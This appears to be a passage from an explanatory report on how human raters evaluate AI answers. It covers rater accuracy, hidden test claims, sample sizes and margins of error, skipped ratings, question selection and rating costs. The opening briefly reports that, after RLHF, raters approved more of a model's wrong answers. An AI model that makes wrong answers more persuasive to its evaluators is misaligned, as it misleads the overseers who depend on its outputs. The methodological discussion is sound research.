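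Raters' error rates can also differ from one system to another. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters approved 41.0% of a model's wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards. Suppose two systems both answer correctly 60% of the time, and raters approve 85% of those correct answers, but approve 41% of one system's wrong answers and 65% of the other's. The first system would score 67% and the second 77%, although they are equally accurate. Applying the same correction to both would widen this false gap, so each system needs its own set of answers known to be correct or wrong.

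### Hidden errors in research reports

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured rater accuracy by hiding claims with known labels among ordinary ones. The raters were PhD students checking long AI-written research reports on control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management.

The student raters had all published in the area they were checking. Each wrote six research questions, and three AI systems produced reports on them. Each student then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. They labelled individual sentences as supported, inconclusive or contradicted, using the wider literature as well as the reports' own sources. They knew they had to pass hidden tests to get full pay.

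The test set had 621 claims, of which 143 were hidden tests. Huang and colleagues made 120 of these by planting errors in real sentences from the reports. Some had a wrong citation, some swapped cause and effect, and others overstated a finding. Planting errors is a practical way to get known labels, because researchers can be sure a sentence is wrong without verifying everything in a difficult subject. The other 23 hidden tests were narrow claims that the cited source supported.

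Working alone, the specialists correctly labelled 87 of the 143 hidden claims (60.8%), though most had felt confident. Someone who rejected every claim unread would have scored 84%, because 120 of the claims were planted errors. The specialists missed between 33 and 56 of these errors, depending on how many of the 23 supported claims they wrongly rejected.

The specialists' other labels may have been wrong less often than four times in ten, because only 27% of the test claims without planted errors turned out to be unsupported. If the specialists accepted 90% of supported claims, they would have caught about 55% of the errors. At those rates, if natural errors were as hard to spot as planted ones, they would have labelled about 81% of the ordinary claims correctly, but they would have reported that 78% were supported when the true figure was 73%.

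Huang and colleagues then had the specialists audit the labels over three more rounds. In each round, an AI fact-checker examined the claims and gave evidence wherever it disagreed with the current label. The specialist compared this evidence with the reason for the current label and decided whether to change the label. Each round used a stronger fact-checker, but the specialists didn't know how good the fact-checkers were.

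Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after the first audit, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third. The changes in the first audit show how this happened:

| Specialist at first | AI fact-checker | Specialist after the audit | Share of hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
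| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

The specialists didn't simply defer to the fact-checker. They accepted about 80% of its correct challenges to their wrong labels, and kept their own label about 83% of the time when they had been right and it was wrong. After the audit, they were more accurate than they had been alone and than the fact-checker, which was right on about 73% of the hidden claims. But when both were wrong at first, the specialists never found the mistake in that round, because only a disagreement triggers an audit.

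The improvement from the second audit to the third was 4.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 7.9. Huang and colleagues calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling whole reports, because claims from the same report aren't independent.

The main weakness is that 84% of the hidden claims were planted errors. The results therefore mostly measure how well people detect altered sentences, and the 23 supported claims are too few to estimate how often specialists reject true ones. A planted error may also be easier for an AI fact-checker to find than a genuine mistake by another AI system, since the two systems might misread the same paper in the same way. If so, the rise to 90.9% overstates how much the ordinary labels improved.

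The study was also small. With each specialist checking three reports, the 15 test reports would have needed only five specialists. The specialists saw the same claims up to four times, and no comparison group rechecked the claims without AI evidence, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. About a month later, the specialists gave the ordinary claims the same labels 92.7% of the time. They were consistent, but they could see the AI fact-checkers' verdicts again and could have repeated their own mistakes.

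The planted errors seem sound, since the specialists confirmed 99.3% of the hidden labels once they learned how the researchers had made them. Fatigue is therefore a more likely cause of the poor first result than faulty labels. In an earlier pilot, Huang and colleagues found that checking one difficult claim could take hours and that attention declined over long sessions. Adding a second person often didn't help, because they tended to defer to the first if the report was even slightly outside their own specialty. This raised agreement but not accuracy.

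Older sets of human labels have similar problems. Huang and colleagues ran their best fact-checker on 200 claims from ExpertQA, a dataset in which experts had labelled AI answers, and its verdicts differed from 90 of the labels. New experts re-examined 30 of these claims without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the program's verdict on 28. The researchers didn't re-examine claims where the label and the program's verdict matched, so this result doesn't give an error rate for the whole dataset. Some of the disagreements were about wording. For example, one claim defined an in-memory database as never saving data to disk, which is false of many such databases but close to how people often describe them.

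The three audits together took the specialists about half as much time as the original labelling. Examining only a random half of the disputes still raised accuracy to 85.3% by the last round.

### What do published studies report?

Few researchers measure rater accuracy this carefully. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, all of which had people evaluate longer texts written by language models.

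Among the papers that gave the number of items, the median was 170 and the range was 10 to 23,040. The most common number of raters was three (32% of the papers that gave a number), followed by two (20%). Only 51% of the papers with more than one rater reported agreement between raters. About 30% explained how they resolved disagreements, most often by majority vote. Just 22% described any quality control, such as training raters or running a pilot.

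None of the 284 papers used a *power analysis*, a calculation made before a study of how many items it needs to detect a difference of a given size. Only 9% reported a standard error, a confidence interval or a similar measure of uncertainty for the human ratings. Researchers therefore seem to copy the usual 170 items and three raters from one another rather than work out how many their own question requires.

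Mei and colleagues counted what papers reported, so some teams may have trained their raters or calculated a sample size without mentioning it. But they also gave a paper credit for any information on a point, however little. About half the papers didn't include the instructions given to raters, so readers can't tell what a label such as "accurate" meant to those raters.

The survey also depended on human judgment. Three assistants and the two lead researchers coded the papers, and on yes-or-no questions the assistants matched the leads' consensus 81% of the time (kappa 0.51). They measured agreement on only five papers, although one of the leads later rechecked 105 more. The percentages could well be off by a few points, but that wouldn't change the overall findings.

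### Raters who use AI without permission

Researchers now also have to consider whether a person did the rating. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written responses from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed some that seemed to come from a language model, as had 60% of those with more than five years' experience.

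The true extent of AI use is hard to determine because the researchers mostly relied on writing style and suspiciously fast work to spot it. They may have missed careful users and suspected some innocent people. Velutharambath and colleagues cite earlier studies, which estimated that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models when asked to write text and found that 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions.

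All these figures concern written responses, and people may be less tempted to use AI when they only have to click "supported" or "not supported". But AI use would also be harder to detect, because there would be no writing to examine. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a method for multiple-choice labels that needs no answer key. It draws on a measure of how much information one worker's labels give about another's beyond what a language model's labels already give, so a worker who just copies the model adds nothing.

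Unauthorized AI use undermines majority voting in particular. If two of an item's three raters copy the same chatbot, its answer becomes the majority label regardless of the third rater's judgment. The two copied labels always match, which raises agreement and makes the ratings look more reliable even though they are less independent. If the chatbot is also the model under test, its own mistakes may be labeled correct.

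Labels copied from a language model could still be more accurate than the raters' own. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared crowdworkers and language models on text-labelling tasks from published research. The researchers prevented the 165 crowdworkers from copying or pasting and screened for bots. The crowdworkers agreed with trained human coders less often than the models did. But researchers can get model labels directly, so when they pay for human judgment, they need to know that people provided it.

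Available precautions make cheating with AI less convenient but don't prevent it. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) asked crowdworkers to label posts about well-being. The study explicitly banned AI, blocked known browser-based AI agents and flagged anyone who selected and copied a post. It acknowledged that no procedure could rule out AI use completely, and someone with a second device could still retype or photograph the text. Velutharambath and colleagues add that a warning against AI may give people the idea of using it.

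Ordinary attention checks won't catch a rater who uses a capable chatbot, because the chatbot will pass them. Researchers could hide some items that current chatbots get wrong and careful people get right, though they would have to keep replacing these as chatbots improve. They could also ask for a short reason for each label, as Menick and colleagues did, and look for nearly identical reasons from different raters. Or they could provide AI help openly. For *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), some judges saw a model's label before giving their own and others labeled without one, which lets researchers measure the model's influence.

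## What can a score on a subset of the test questions show?

GopherCite scored 80.0% on a subset of 115 questions from Natural Questions and 66.9% on a subset of 121 from ELI5. Most readers want to use such scores to judge something broader, such as how well the system answers questions of that type or whether it is better than a rival. A subset of this size can show large differences between systems, but usually not small ones. It can represent the whole benchmark only if the questions left out are similar to those included.

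### Where GopherCite's questions came from

Besides saving money, Menick and colleagues wanted to leave out questions that were too similar to GopherCite's training data, because the model could score well on them by repeating memorized answers. They therefore filtered the Natural Questions validation set down to 307 questions. They filtered ELI5's test questions for different reasons, mainly to get human answers they could fairly compare with GopherCite's, and then drew 150 at random.

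| Dataset | What the filter removed | Likely effect on the remaining questions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Questions that shared their wording, answer or Wikipedia page with the training data | More obscure subjects and less common answers |
| Natural Questions | Questions without both a short and a long reference answer | Every question has an answer on Wikipedia |
| ELI5 | Questions whose top Reddit reply had no link to a source | Easier to support with a web page |
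| ELI5 | Questions for which the top search results included the ELI5 forum | GopherCite can't just copy a human reply |
| ELI5 | Questions whose top reply was under 316 or over 1,313 characters | Fewer trivial questions and fewer that need a long explanation |
| ELI5 | Questions whose top reply had later edits | Human replies that make sense outside their Reddit thread |

The first Natural Questions filter probably lowers the score, and the second probably raises it. A common answer such as "the United States" is likely to occur somewhere in the training data, so the first filter removes nearly every question with that answer. The remaining questions include ones about the date the ship *Hector* reached Pictou and the first-day takings of an Assamese film. These are harder than typical queries. But the second filter removes questions annotators couldn't answer from Wikipedia, which would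 have been harder still.

The ELI5 filters made the task easier for GopherCite. If a Reddit user linked to a source, a web page that supports an answer probably exists, and GopherCite has a good chance of finding one. The filters also made the human answers harder to beat, because people who cite sources and write at moderate length tend to give better replies than average. Menick and colleagues point out both effects.

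GopherCite's 66.9% is therefore probably higher than it would have been on a random sample of ELI5. Raters preferred GopherCite's answers to human ones in 42.9% of comparisons. That figure could be too high or too low, since easier questions help GopherCite and better human replies hurt it. Menick and colleagues warn against comparing it with WebGPT's results on ELI5, because the two projects used different questions and raters.

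### The margin of error

Even a random subset can be a little easier or harder than the questions it came from. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. A score on the subset then estimates the score on the pool, and a margin of error describes how far off that estimate is likely to be.

To calculate the margin, count each question as 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. If a share p of the pool would pass, the average of these numbers is p. Because 0 and 1 don't change when squared, the average of their squares is also p. The variance, which is the average square minus the square of the average, is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n, and taking the square root gives the standard error:

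standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With enough questions, the score follows a bell curve around p. About 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard errors of its centre and 95% lies within 1.96, so the margin of error is

z√(p(1 − p)/n)

where z is 1.645 or 1.96. For GopherCite's score on Natural Questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/115), or 0.0373. Multiplying by 1.645 gives 0.061, which matches the 80.0% ± 6.1 that Menick and colleagues published. Many papers use 95% confidence instead, which would widen the margin to 7.3 points. Because n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

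The bell curve is a poor approximation when there are few questions, or when nearly all the answers pass or nearly all fail. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests in which they knew the true score. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a system passes all of 20 questions, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, even though the system could still fail other questions.

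They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927 that handles such cases better. For 20 passes out of 20, the 95% Wilson interval is 84% to 100%. For GopherCite's 92 passes out of 115, the choice of formula hardly matters. The 90% interval is 73.2% to 85.4% by Wilson's formula and 73.9% to 86.1% by the simpler one. The choice matters more for the reference answers that raters saw with a random sentence, of which 4 out of 115 passed. The 90% interval starts at 0.7% by the simpler formula and 1.6% by Wilson's.

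Both formulas assume that the questions are independent. Miller gives the example of MGSM, a mathematics benchmark with the same 250 problems in ten languages. A model that can't solve a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. Accounting for these related results raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 questions provided about as much information as 700 independent ones. Human ratings can be related in the same way if several questions concern the same web page, or if one unusually strict person rates a large share of the answers.

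The margin also leaves out mistakes that all the raters share, and adding questions doesn't correct them.

### How many questions does a comparison need?

Raters accepted four more of the reference answers than of GopherCite's best answers, a gap of 3.5 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap would be about 5.1 points, the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. The 95% interval for the reference answers' lead would run from −6.5 to 13.5 points, so GopherCite could be somewhat better than the references or a good deal worse.

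Raters judged GopherCite and the reference answers on the same questions, which can make a comparison more precise, but no arrangement of these results would establish which was better. The evidence for the reference answers would be strongest if they passed on four questions where GopherCite failed and the two had the same result on all the others. If the two were equally good, each of those four questions would be equally likely to favour either side. All four would favour the same side one time in eight (12.5%), which is well above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If the two differed on more questions, the evidence would be weaker, because some of those questions must have favoured GopherCite.

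The same 115 questions are enough to distinguish GopherCite's score from that of FiD-DPR, the earlier question-answering system. The scores differ by 21.7 points, and the margin of error on that difference would be only 11.6 points at 95% confidence even if the scores came from separate sets of questions.

To do a power analysis, researchers have to choose a *significance level*, which is the risk of declaring a difference between systems that are equally good, and the *power*, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. The usual choices are 5% and 80%.

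At 5% significance, an observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of exceeding that, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. For two systems with true rates p₁ and p₂, each tested on its own n questions, this gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Researchers would need about 900 questions per system (7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1275)/0.0025) to tell a true rate of 80% from one of 85%. With 115 questions per system, they would detect that gap only about 17% of the time. If one system's true rate were 80%, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the other's were about 92% or higher, or about 64% or lower.

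Testing both systems on the same questions reduces the number of questions needed to compare them, because some questions are easy for every system and others are hard for all of them. If each system gets its own set, one may get more of the easy questions by chance. With a shared set, only the questions on which the systems get different results affect the gap between their scores. If two systems differ on a share d of the questions and their scores differ by δ, the variance of the difference per question is d − δ².

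Suppose one system passes 80 of every 100 questions and another passes 85. If their results are unrelated, they will differ on about 29 of the 100, and the variance is the same as with separate sets of questions. If they differ on only 15, with the better system passing ten of those and the other passing five, the variance falls by almost half, and about 460 questions are enough. In the best case, the better system passes every question the other does plus five more, and about 150 questions are enough.

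Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured this effect for more than 100,000 pairs of language models. On many benchmarks, using the same questions roughly halved the variance, which also halves the number of questions needed:

| True rates | Questions per system, separate sets | Questions in a shared set, if sharing halves the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 82% | 6,000 | 3,000 |
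| 80% and 85% | 900 | 450 |
| 80% and 90% | 200 | 100 |

All of Wang's data came from benchmarks that mark answers as correct or incorrect, so the saving may differ for human ratings. If raters often make random mistakes, two systems will get different labels on questions where their answers are equally good, and a shared set will help less.

Averaging several answers from each system to the same question can make smaller differences between systems detectable. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the gap between two models scoring near 50% must be about 11 points to be significant with separate sets of problems, or 8 with a shared set. With a shared set and many answers per problem, 2 to 4 points is enough. This is practical when a program marks the answers, but paid raters would have to judge every extra answer.

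Some recent benchmarks consist of fewer than 100 very difficult tasks, perhaps because their designers think a system can't pass such tasks by luck. Wang accepts this argument for an extraordinary achievement, such as solving an important open problem, where one success is enough. But once several systems pass some of the tasks and fail others, their scores are as noisy as those on any other small test.

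Comparing many systems at once also makes it more likely that some differences will appear significant by chance. The published Natural Questions results cover 11 combinations of answers and evidence, which form 55 pairs. If all 11 were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce two or three "significant" differences on average. The software package *evalci* corrects for this. *evalci* (2026) reports a reanalysis of a public comparison of language models, in which a third of the gaps between neighbouring models on the leaderboard were not statistically significant.

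### Questions without ratings

The filters left 307 of the Natural Questions, but the published scores use only 115 of them. Menick and colleagues let raters skip questions, so some answers got none of their three ratings. To compare all the systems on the same questions, the researchers kept only those for which every system had a rated answer. The same rule left 121 of the 150 ELI5 questions.

Under this rule, a missing rating for one system removes the question for all of them. If each of the 11 combinations had ratings for a random 91.5% of the questions, only about 115 questions would have ratings for all 11. GopherCite's own answers may therefore have had ratings on many of the other 192 questions. Also publishing a score based on all of a system's rated answers, alongside the score on the shared questions, would use more of the ratings the researchers paid for.

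If the 115 questions with a full set of ratings had been a random sample of the 307, GopherCite's estimated rate on all 307 would be 80.0%, with a margin of error of about 4.9 points at 90% confidence. This margin is smaller than 6.1 points because more than a third of the 307 results are already known.

Without that assumption, we know only that 92 of the 115 rated answers passed. The overall rate could be anywhere from 30% (92/307), if the other 192 all failed, to 93% (284/307), if they all passed. Neither extreme is believable, but less extreme cases still matter. For example, if 60% of the other answers would have passed, the overall rate would be 67%. On ELI5, where only 29 questions were missing, the rate could be anywhere from 54% to 73%.

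How much the skips matter depends on why they happened. If a rater's internet connection failed or a session ended early, the missing questions are a random selection, so the margin of error is wider but the score is not biased. Skips are also fairly harmless when they depend only on something unrelated to answer quality, such as a question's position in a long session.

A skip is more worrying if the rater found the question confusing or the subject unfamiliar. GopherCite probably did worse on such questions too, so leaving them out would raise its score. Skips that depend on the answer are worse still, because a rater who can't tell whether an answer makes sense should mark it not plausible. Skipping the question instead removes a probable failure from the data.

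Comparing systems only on the questions that were rated for all of them may make the systems look more alike than they are. Suppose a weak system gives an incoherent answer to a difficult question and all three raters skip the answer. The question is then dropped for every system, including one that answered it well. The remaining questions are the ones on which even the weak systems produced something that people could rate.

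The paper doesn't explain why raters skipped questions, but chance seems unlikely to explain most of the gaps. If an answer lacked a rating only when all three raters skipped it, each rater would have to skip about 44% of the time for 8.5% of answers to go unrated by coincidence. It is more likely that certain questions put off all three raters. In that case, the gaps would also tend to fall on the same questions for different systems, and each system would be missing more than 8.5% of its ratings.

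Researchers can check for bias by comparing the questions with and without ratings. On Natural Questions, they could compare how often GopherCite's short answers matched the answer key for the 115 rated questions and the 192 unrated ones. A much lower match rate among the unrated questions would suggest that the 80.0% score is too high. On ELI5, they could compare the reward model's scores for the two groups. Preventing the gaps would be better still. Researchers could replace the skip button with a "can't judge" label that asks for a reason, then send those answers to another rater.

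### Random questions or informative ones?

Many questions don't help to compare systems. If every system answers a question perfectly, or every system fails it, paying raters to judge the answers doesn't show which system is better. Choosing questions on which the systems are likely to differ could therefore save money.

Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, tested several ways of doing this with existing human ratings of machine translations and summaries. Because people had already rated all the items, the researchers could choose a subset and compare its ranking of the systems with the full ranking. Their measure of success also took into account how confidently the ratings placed one system above another. They tried five methods, four of which use automatic scores that a program gives to each system's output:

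- *Consistency* favours items on which the automatic scores rank the systems in much the same order as they do on the whole set.
- *Diversity* favours items for which the systems' outputs differ most from one another. It doesn't need automatic scores.
- *Variance* favours items on which the systems' automatic scores are furthest apart.
- *Difficulty* favours items with the lowest average automatic score.
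- *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, estimates how hard each item is and how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. It favours items that do well on both.

The first two columns of figures show how many items each method needed to rank the systems as well as a random subset did. The last column shows how far the systems' average scores on the chosen translations were from their averages on the full set.

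| Method | Translation: items needed | Summaries: items needed | Translation: error in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 100% | 0.008 |
| Consistency | 71.4% | 70.6% | 0.031 |
| Diversity | 76.8% | 88.7% | 0.036 |
| Variance | 81.0% | 82.8% | 0.046 |
| Difficulty | 85.0% | 73.7% | 0.055 |
| Item response theory | 87.2% | 99.5% | 0.028 |

Choosing items by consistency gave the best ranking for a given subset size in both tasks and saved nearly 30% of the items. It also divided the translation systems into an average of 3.7 statistically distinct groups, compared with 2.6 for random subsets. The summarization results are less certain because that dataset has only 100 items.

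Choosing hard items saves less rating time than the reduction in items suggests, because hard items take longer to rate. In one set of translation data, raters spent less than ten seconds on some three-word items and more than three minutes on some longer ones. Difficulty and rating time had a modest correlation of 0.33, so a subset of the hardest items takes longer to rate than a random subset of the same size. Zouhar and colleagues advise against choosing items by difficulty, partly for this reason. When they estimated rating time from text length and gave every selection method the same total rating time, all five still produced slightly better rankings of the translation systems than random selection did.

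Researchers sometimes have to choose questions before they have any system outputs. Zouhar and colleagues trained models to predict from the source text alone which items would be useful. Selecting items by predicted diversity required 78.7% as many as random selection, almost as good as using diversity measured from real outputs. Selecting by predicted difficulty required 106.9% as many, which is worse than random selection.

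These methods are harder to apply to a benchmark without ground truth, because most of them need a good automatic score. When Zouhar and colleagues used scores based on word overlap, the selected questions were no better than a random sample and sometimes worse. When no good score is available, they recommend selecting questions by how much the systems' answers differ. For a system like GopherCite, the comparison would have to include the quotes, since two systems could both answer "Castleford" but support it with very different evidence.

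Selection can also hide errors. If the automatic score is high for answers whose quotes are nearly but not quite sufficient, selecting low-scoring answers for human rating will rarely pick them up. Raters would then miss the mistakes they are most needed to catch. Selection can also be unfair to a system if researchers choose questions that are hard for it and then include it in the test.

### Ranking systems and estimating a rate

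All five methods improved the ranking, but the last column of the table shows that their errors in the average score were 3.5 to 7 times as large as with random selection. Zouhar and colleagues expected this, because the average score on a subset of unusual items is likely to differ from the average on the full set.

Suppose two systems answer 1,000 questions. Both pass the same 700 and fail the same 100. System A alone passes 120 and system B alone passes 80, so their true supported-and-plausible rates are 82% and 78%. If researchers could somehow pick out the 200 questions on which the systems differ, raters would pass 60% of A's answers and 40% of B's. This would rank the systems correctly with a fifth of the ratings, but the 60% would understate A's true rate by 22 points.

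Researchers can correct for deliberate selection if they know how each question got into the subset. Suppose a benchmark has 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones, and raters judge answers to a random 50 of each. If 45 of the easy answers and 20 of the hard ones pass, the raw score is 65%. Weighting each group by its share of the benchmark gives 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%, or 80%. This works because the researchers chose questions at random within each group. If they had picked the 50 hardest questions in each group, they could not have used weighting to estimate the score on the rest.

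*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) used similar weights but didn't need results from earlier systems. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated how much each question required each of 16 abilities, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science. A program then grouped similar questions, chose one from each group and weighted it by the group's size. The final estimate combined this weighted score with predictions for the remaining questions. With 0.25% of the questions from a large collection of benchmarks, the estimate came within 3.2 percentage points of the full score on average. But these benchmarks have answer keys, and the method hasn't been shown to predict human judgments of evidence.

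Random selection is hard to beat for estimating a rate. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, compared selection methods on 70 automatically scored benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, scores from a random 10% of the questions were off by 3.2 points on average, and scores from a random half were off by 1.1. Across all the subset sizes they tried, random selection had an average error of 3.5 points, compared with 6.5 for Anchor Points, a method that chooses questions based on earlier models' results.

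The main weakness of random selection is that it occasionally produces a large error. Language models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so a subset that happens to be easy raises all their scores together. Testing more models on that subset won't reveal the error or average it out. The shared error has little effect on the models' ranking, but it makes every model's rate wrong in the same direction.

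Ling and colleagues reduce this risk by drawing many random subsets and testing a few inexpensive models on a larger pool of questions. They then keep the subset on which the models' scores are closest to their scores on the pool. This lowered the average error on the text benchmarks from 3.5 points to 2.9. For human ratings, researchers could use a reward model's scores in the same way, though the benefit would depend on how well those scores track the raters' judgments.

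A statistical model can also predict the full score from the questions raters have judged. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, got smaller errors this way than earlier methods did, except when they had very little data from other models. But the prediction depends on new models behaving like old ones. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) cites an earlier finding that regression on randomly chosen questions outperformed most methods of selecting questions, and that those methods got worse when new models were better than the old ones.

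Researchers who want both a rate and a ranking can have raters judge a random subset first, then add questions on which the systems' answers differ. They should calculate the rate from the random questions alone or weight the added questions properly. Pooling the two sets without weighting would make the score depend on how many questions the researchers added.

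## What does rating cost, and how should a fixed budget be divided?

Every extra question, system or rater makes human rating cost more, because people have to read more answers. Researchers with a fixed budget can add to one only by cutting another.

### Adding up the bill

Suppose researchers put N questions to each of M systems and have K people rate each answer. They need N × M × K usable ratings. If a rating takes t minutes and raters earn w dollars an hour, each rating costs wt/60 dollars in pay. The platform adds a fee, which is a share f of the pay. Researchers also throw out a share d of the ratings, for example because the raters failed an attention check, and have to buy replacements. Recruiting and testing the raters adds a cost S, which doesn't depend on how many answers they go on to rate. The total is

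cost = N × M × K × (wt/60) × (1 + f)/(1 − d) + S

Our example is a small evaluation with 200 questions, three systems and three raters per answer. We assume that a rating takes three minutes, raters earn $20 an hour and the platform charges 30%. We also assume that 15% of the ratings are unusable, about the share of people who failed GopherCite's attention check, and that 60 applicants take a paid 20-minute entrance test.

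| Part of the cost | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for usable ratings | 1,800 ratings, or 90 hours at $20 | $1,800 |
| Pay for discarded ratings | 318 ratings, or about 16 hours | $2,118 |
| Platform fee on ratings | 30% of $2,118 | $2,753 |
| Entrance test | 20 hours at $20, plus the 30% fee | $3,273 |

The evaluation costs about $5.45 per answer, and pay for usable ratings makes up 55% of the total. Evaluating a fourth system would add $918. These figures exclude the time researchers spend writing instructions, answering raters' questions and rating the items for the entrance test.

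The number of minutes per rating is hard to guess and has a large effect on the total cost. If each rating in this example took ten minutes, as WebGPT's full comparisons did, the evaluation would cost about $9,700. Timing a few people on a dozen items first is an inexpensive way to avoid underestimating the cost.

### Why one answer costs $3 and another $86

Published prices differ far more than hourly wages do. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, October 2026) reports a cost of about $7.50 to check a single claim. The researchers collected 170 answers from language models to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. A program split the answers into claims, and three native Japanese speakers from an annotation company judged every claim separately.

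Each judgment took about three minutes and cost $2.50. The checker read the question and the full answer, looked through up to ten web pages, and decided whether they supported the claim, refuted it or left it open. The checker also marked how important the claim was to the question and copied the passage that decided the judgment. With more than 11 claims per answer, the total cost was $14,632, or about $86 per answer.

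For MAVIS, the benchmark of questions about images, Song and colleagues paid graduate students $1.50 for each answer they rated. Two students rated each answer, so the total cost per answer was $3. The students already had the documents each answer cited. They graded how well those documents supported the answer, how relevant the answer was, and how fully it covered a list of facts prepared in advance.

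Time spent and hourly price contribute about equally to the 29-fold difference. Niwa's checkers spent a combined 104 minutes on each answer. Song's students would have spent about 20 minutes if they worked at the same speed as in their entrance test, which took them roughly 100 minutes for ten answers. The annotation company charged about $50 per hour of checking, whereas the students earned about $9 an hour at that speed. The $50 includes the company's overheads and any profit, so it isn't what the checkers earned.

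| | Niwa and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Find evidence for every claim | Compare the answer with supplied documents |
| People per item | 3 | 2 |
| Total time per answer | 104 minutes | About 20 minutes |
| Price per hour of work | About $50, charged by a company | About $9, paid to students |
| Price per answer | $86 | $3 |

Niwa and colleagues limited the cost of checking in several ways. A program first searched for pages and kept only those on an approved list of websites. The checkers read these pages in order and stopped once they could decide. The researchers also left out PDF files, because checking documents of dozens of pages would have cost too much. Savings like these can affect the results. The checkers couldn't settle 29% of the claims, and the evidence for some of those may well have been in a PDF.

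Only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question. The rest were supplementary, irrelevant or, in a few cases, part of a refusal to answer. Checking only the direct claims would have cost about $21 per answer, if they took no longer than average to check and could be picked out cheaply. Researchers who want to know whether the main point is right could check every direct claim and a random sample of the others. They would have to weight the sampled claims or report the two results separately.

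Screening adds to both prices. Song's team paid graduate students $15 to take the ten-answer test and paid the crowdworkers who labelled the benchmark $5 to take a shorter one. The crowdworkers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and could apply only if they had completed more than 10,000 tasks and had an approval rate above 98%. Filtering by work history is free, but it shows only that earlier clients accepted a person's work. A paid test gives better evidence but can be expensive if few people pass. If one applicant in ten passes a $5 test, each recruit costs $50 before rating anything.

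### Pay, time limits and unfamiliar subjects

Paying raters a fixed price per answer rewards speed. At $1.50 an answer, someone who takes ten minutes earns $9 an hour and someone who takes five earns $18. A rater who opens another page to check a doubtful quote therefore earns less per hour. Paying by the hour removes the incentive to rush, although an employer can restore it by setting targets for the number of answers.

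Most of what the public knows about these jobs comes from the workers. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarized a 2023 Bloomberg investigation into people who reviewed answers by Bard, as Google's chatbot was then called. The reviewers worked for the contracting companies Appen and Accenture, reportedly under heavy time pressure and for as little as $14 an hour.

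Later accounts describe similar problems. In June 2024, The Christian Science Monitor reported on people who had worked on Gemini, Google's successor to Bard. Mariangela Mihai, an assistant professor of anthropology, and others accused recruiters of misleading them about the job. Another person said the companies constantly need new workers because they "burn people out pretty fast". A report by CWA, a North American communications workers' union, quotes a writing evaluator at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm, who felt treated like a robot. The union campaigns for such workers, so it may have selected the most striking complaints.

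The clearest report of raters having to judge subjects they don't know also concerns Gemini. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* (December 2024), GlobalLogic's contractors could previously skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise in, for example, coding or mathematics. New guidance that TechCrunch had seen told them not to skip such prompts, but to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the field. They could still skip prompts that were missing much of the information or contained harmful material that required a special consent form.

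One contractor objected that skipping had let someone better qualified do the rating. Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. A spokesperson told Engadget that the new wording wouldn't necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because raters were to assess only what they understood.

Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is backed by a measurement. A rater who knows no medicine can tell whether a medical answer is readable, but their judgment of whether the dose is right is close to a guess, and counting it as much as a doctor's does harm. The notes about missing knowledge would help only if somebody used them to separate these two kinds of judgment. The old rule also had a drawback, because skipped questions can bias the sample.

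None of these reports measured whether low pay, short deadlines or unfamiliar subjects made ratings less accurate. Research on rating offers only indirect evidence, such as the fatigue in the *DeepFact* pilot and the many mistakes that Wen and colleagues' raters made under a three-minute limit. Raters with too little time or knowledge very likely make more errors, but how many more is unknown.

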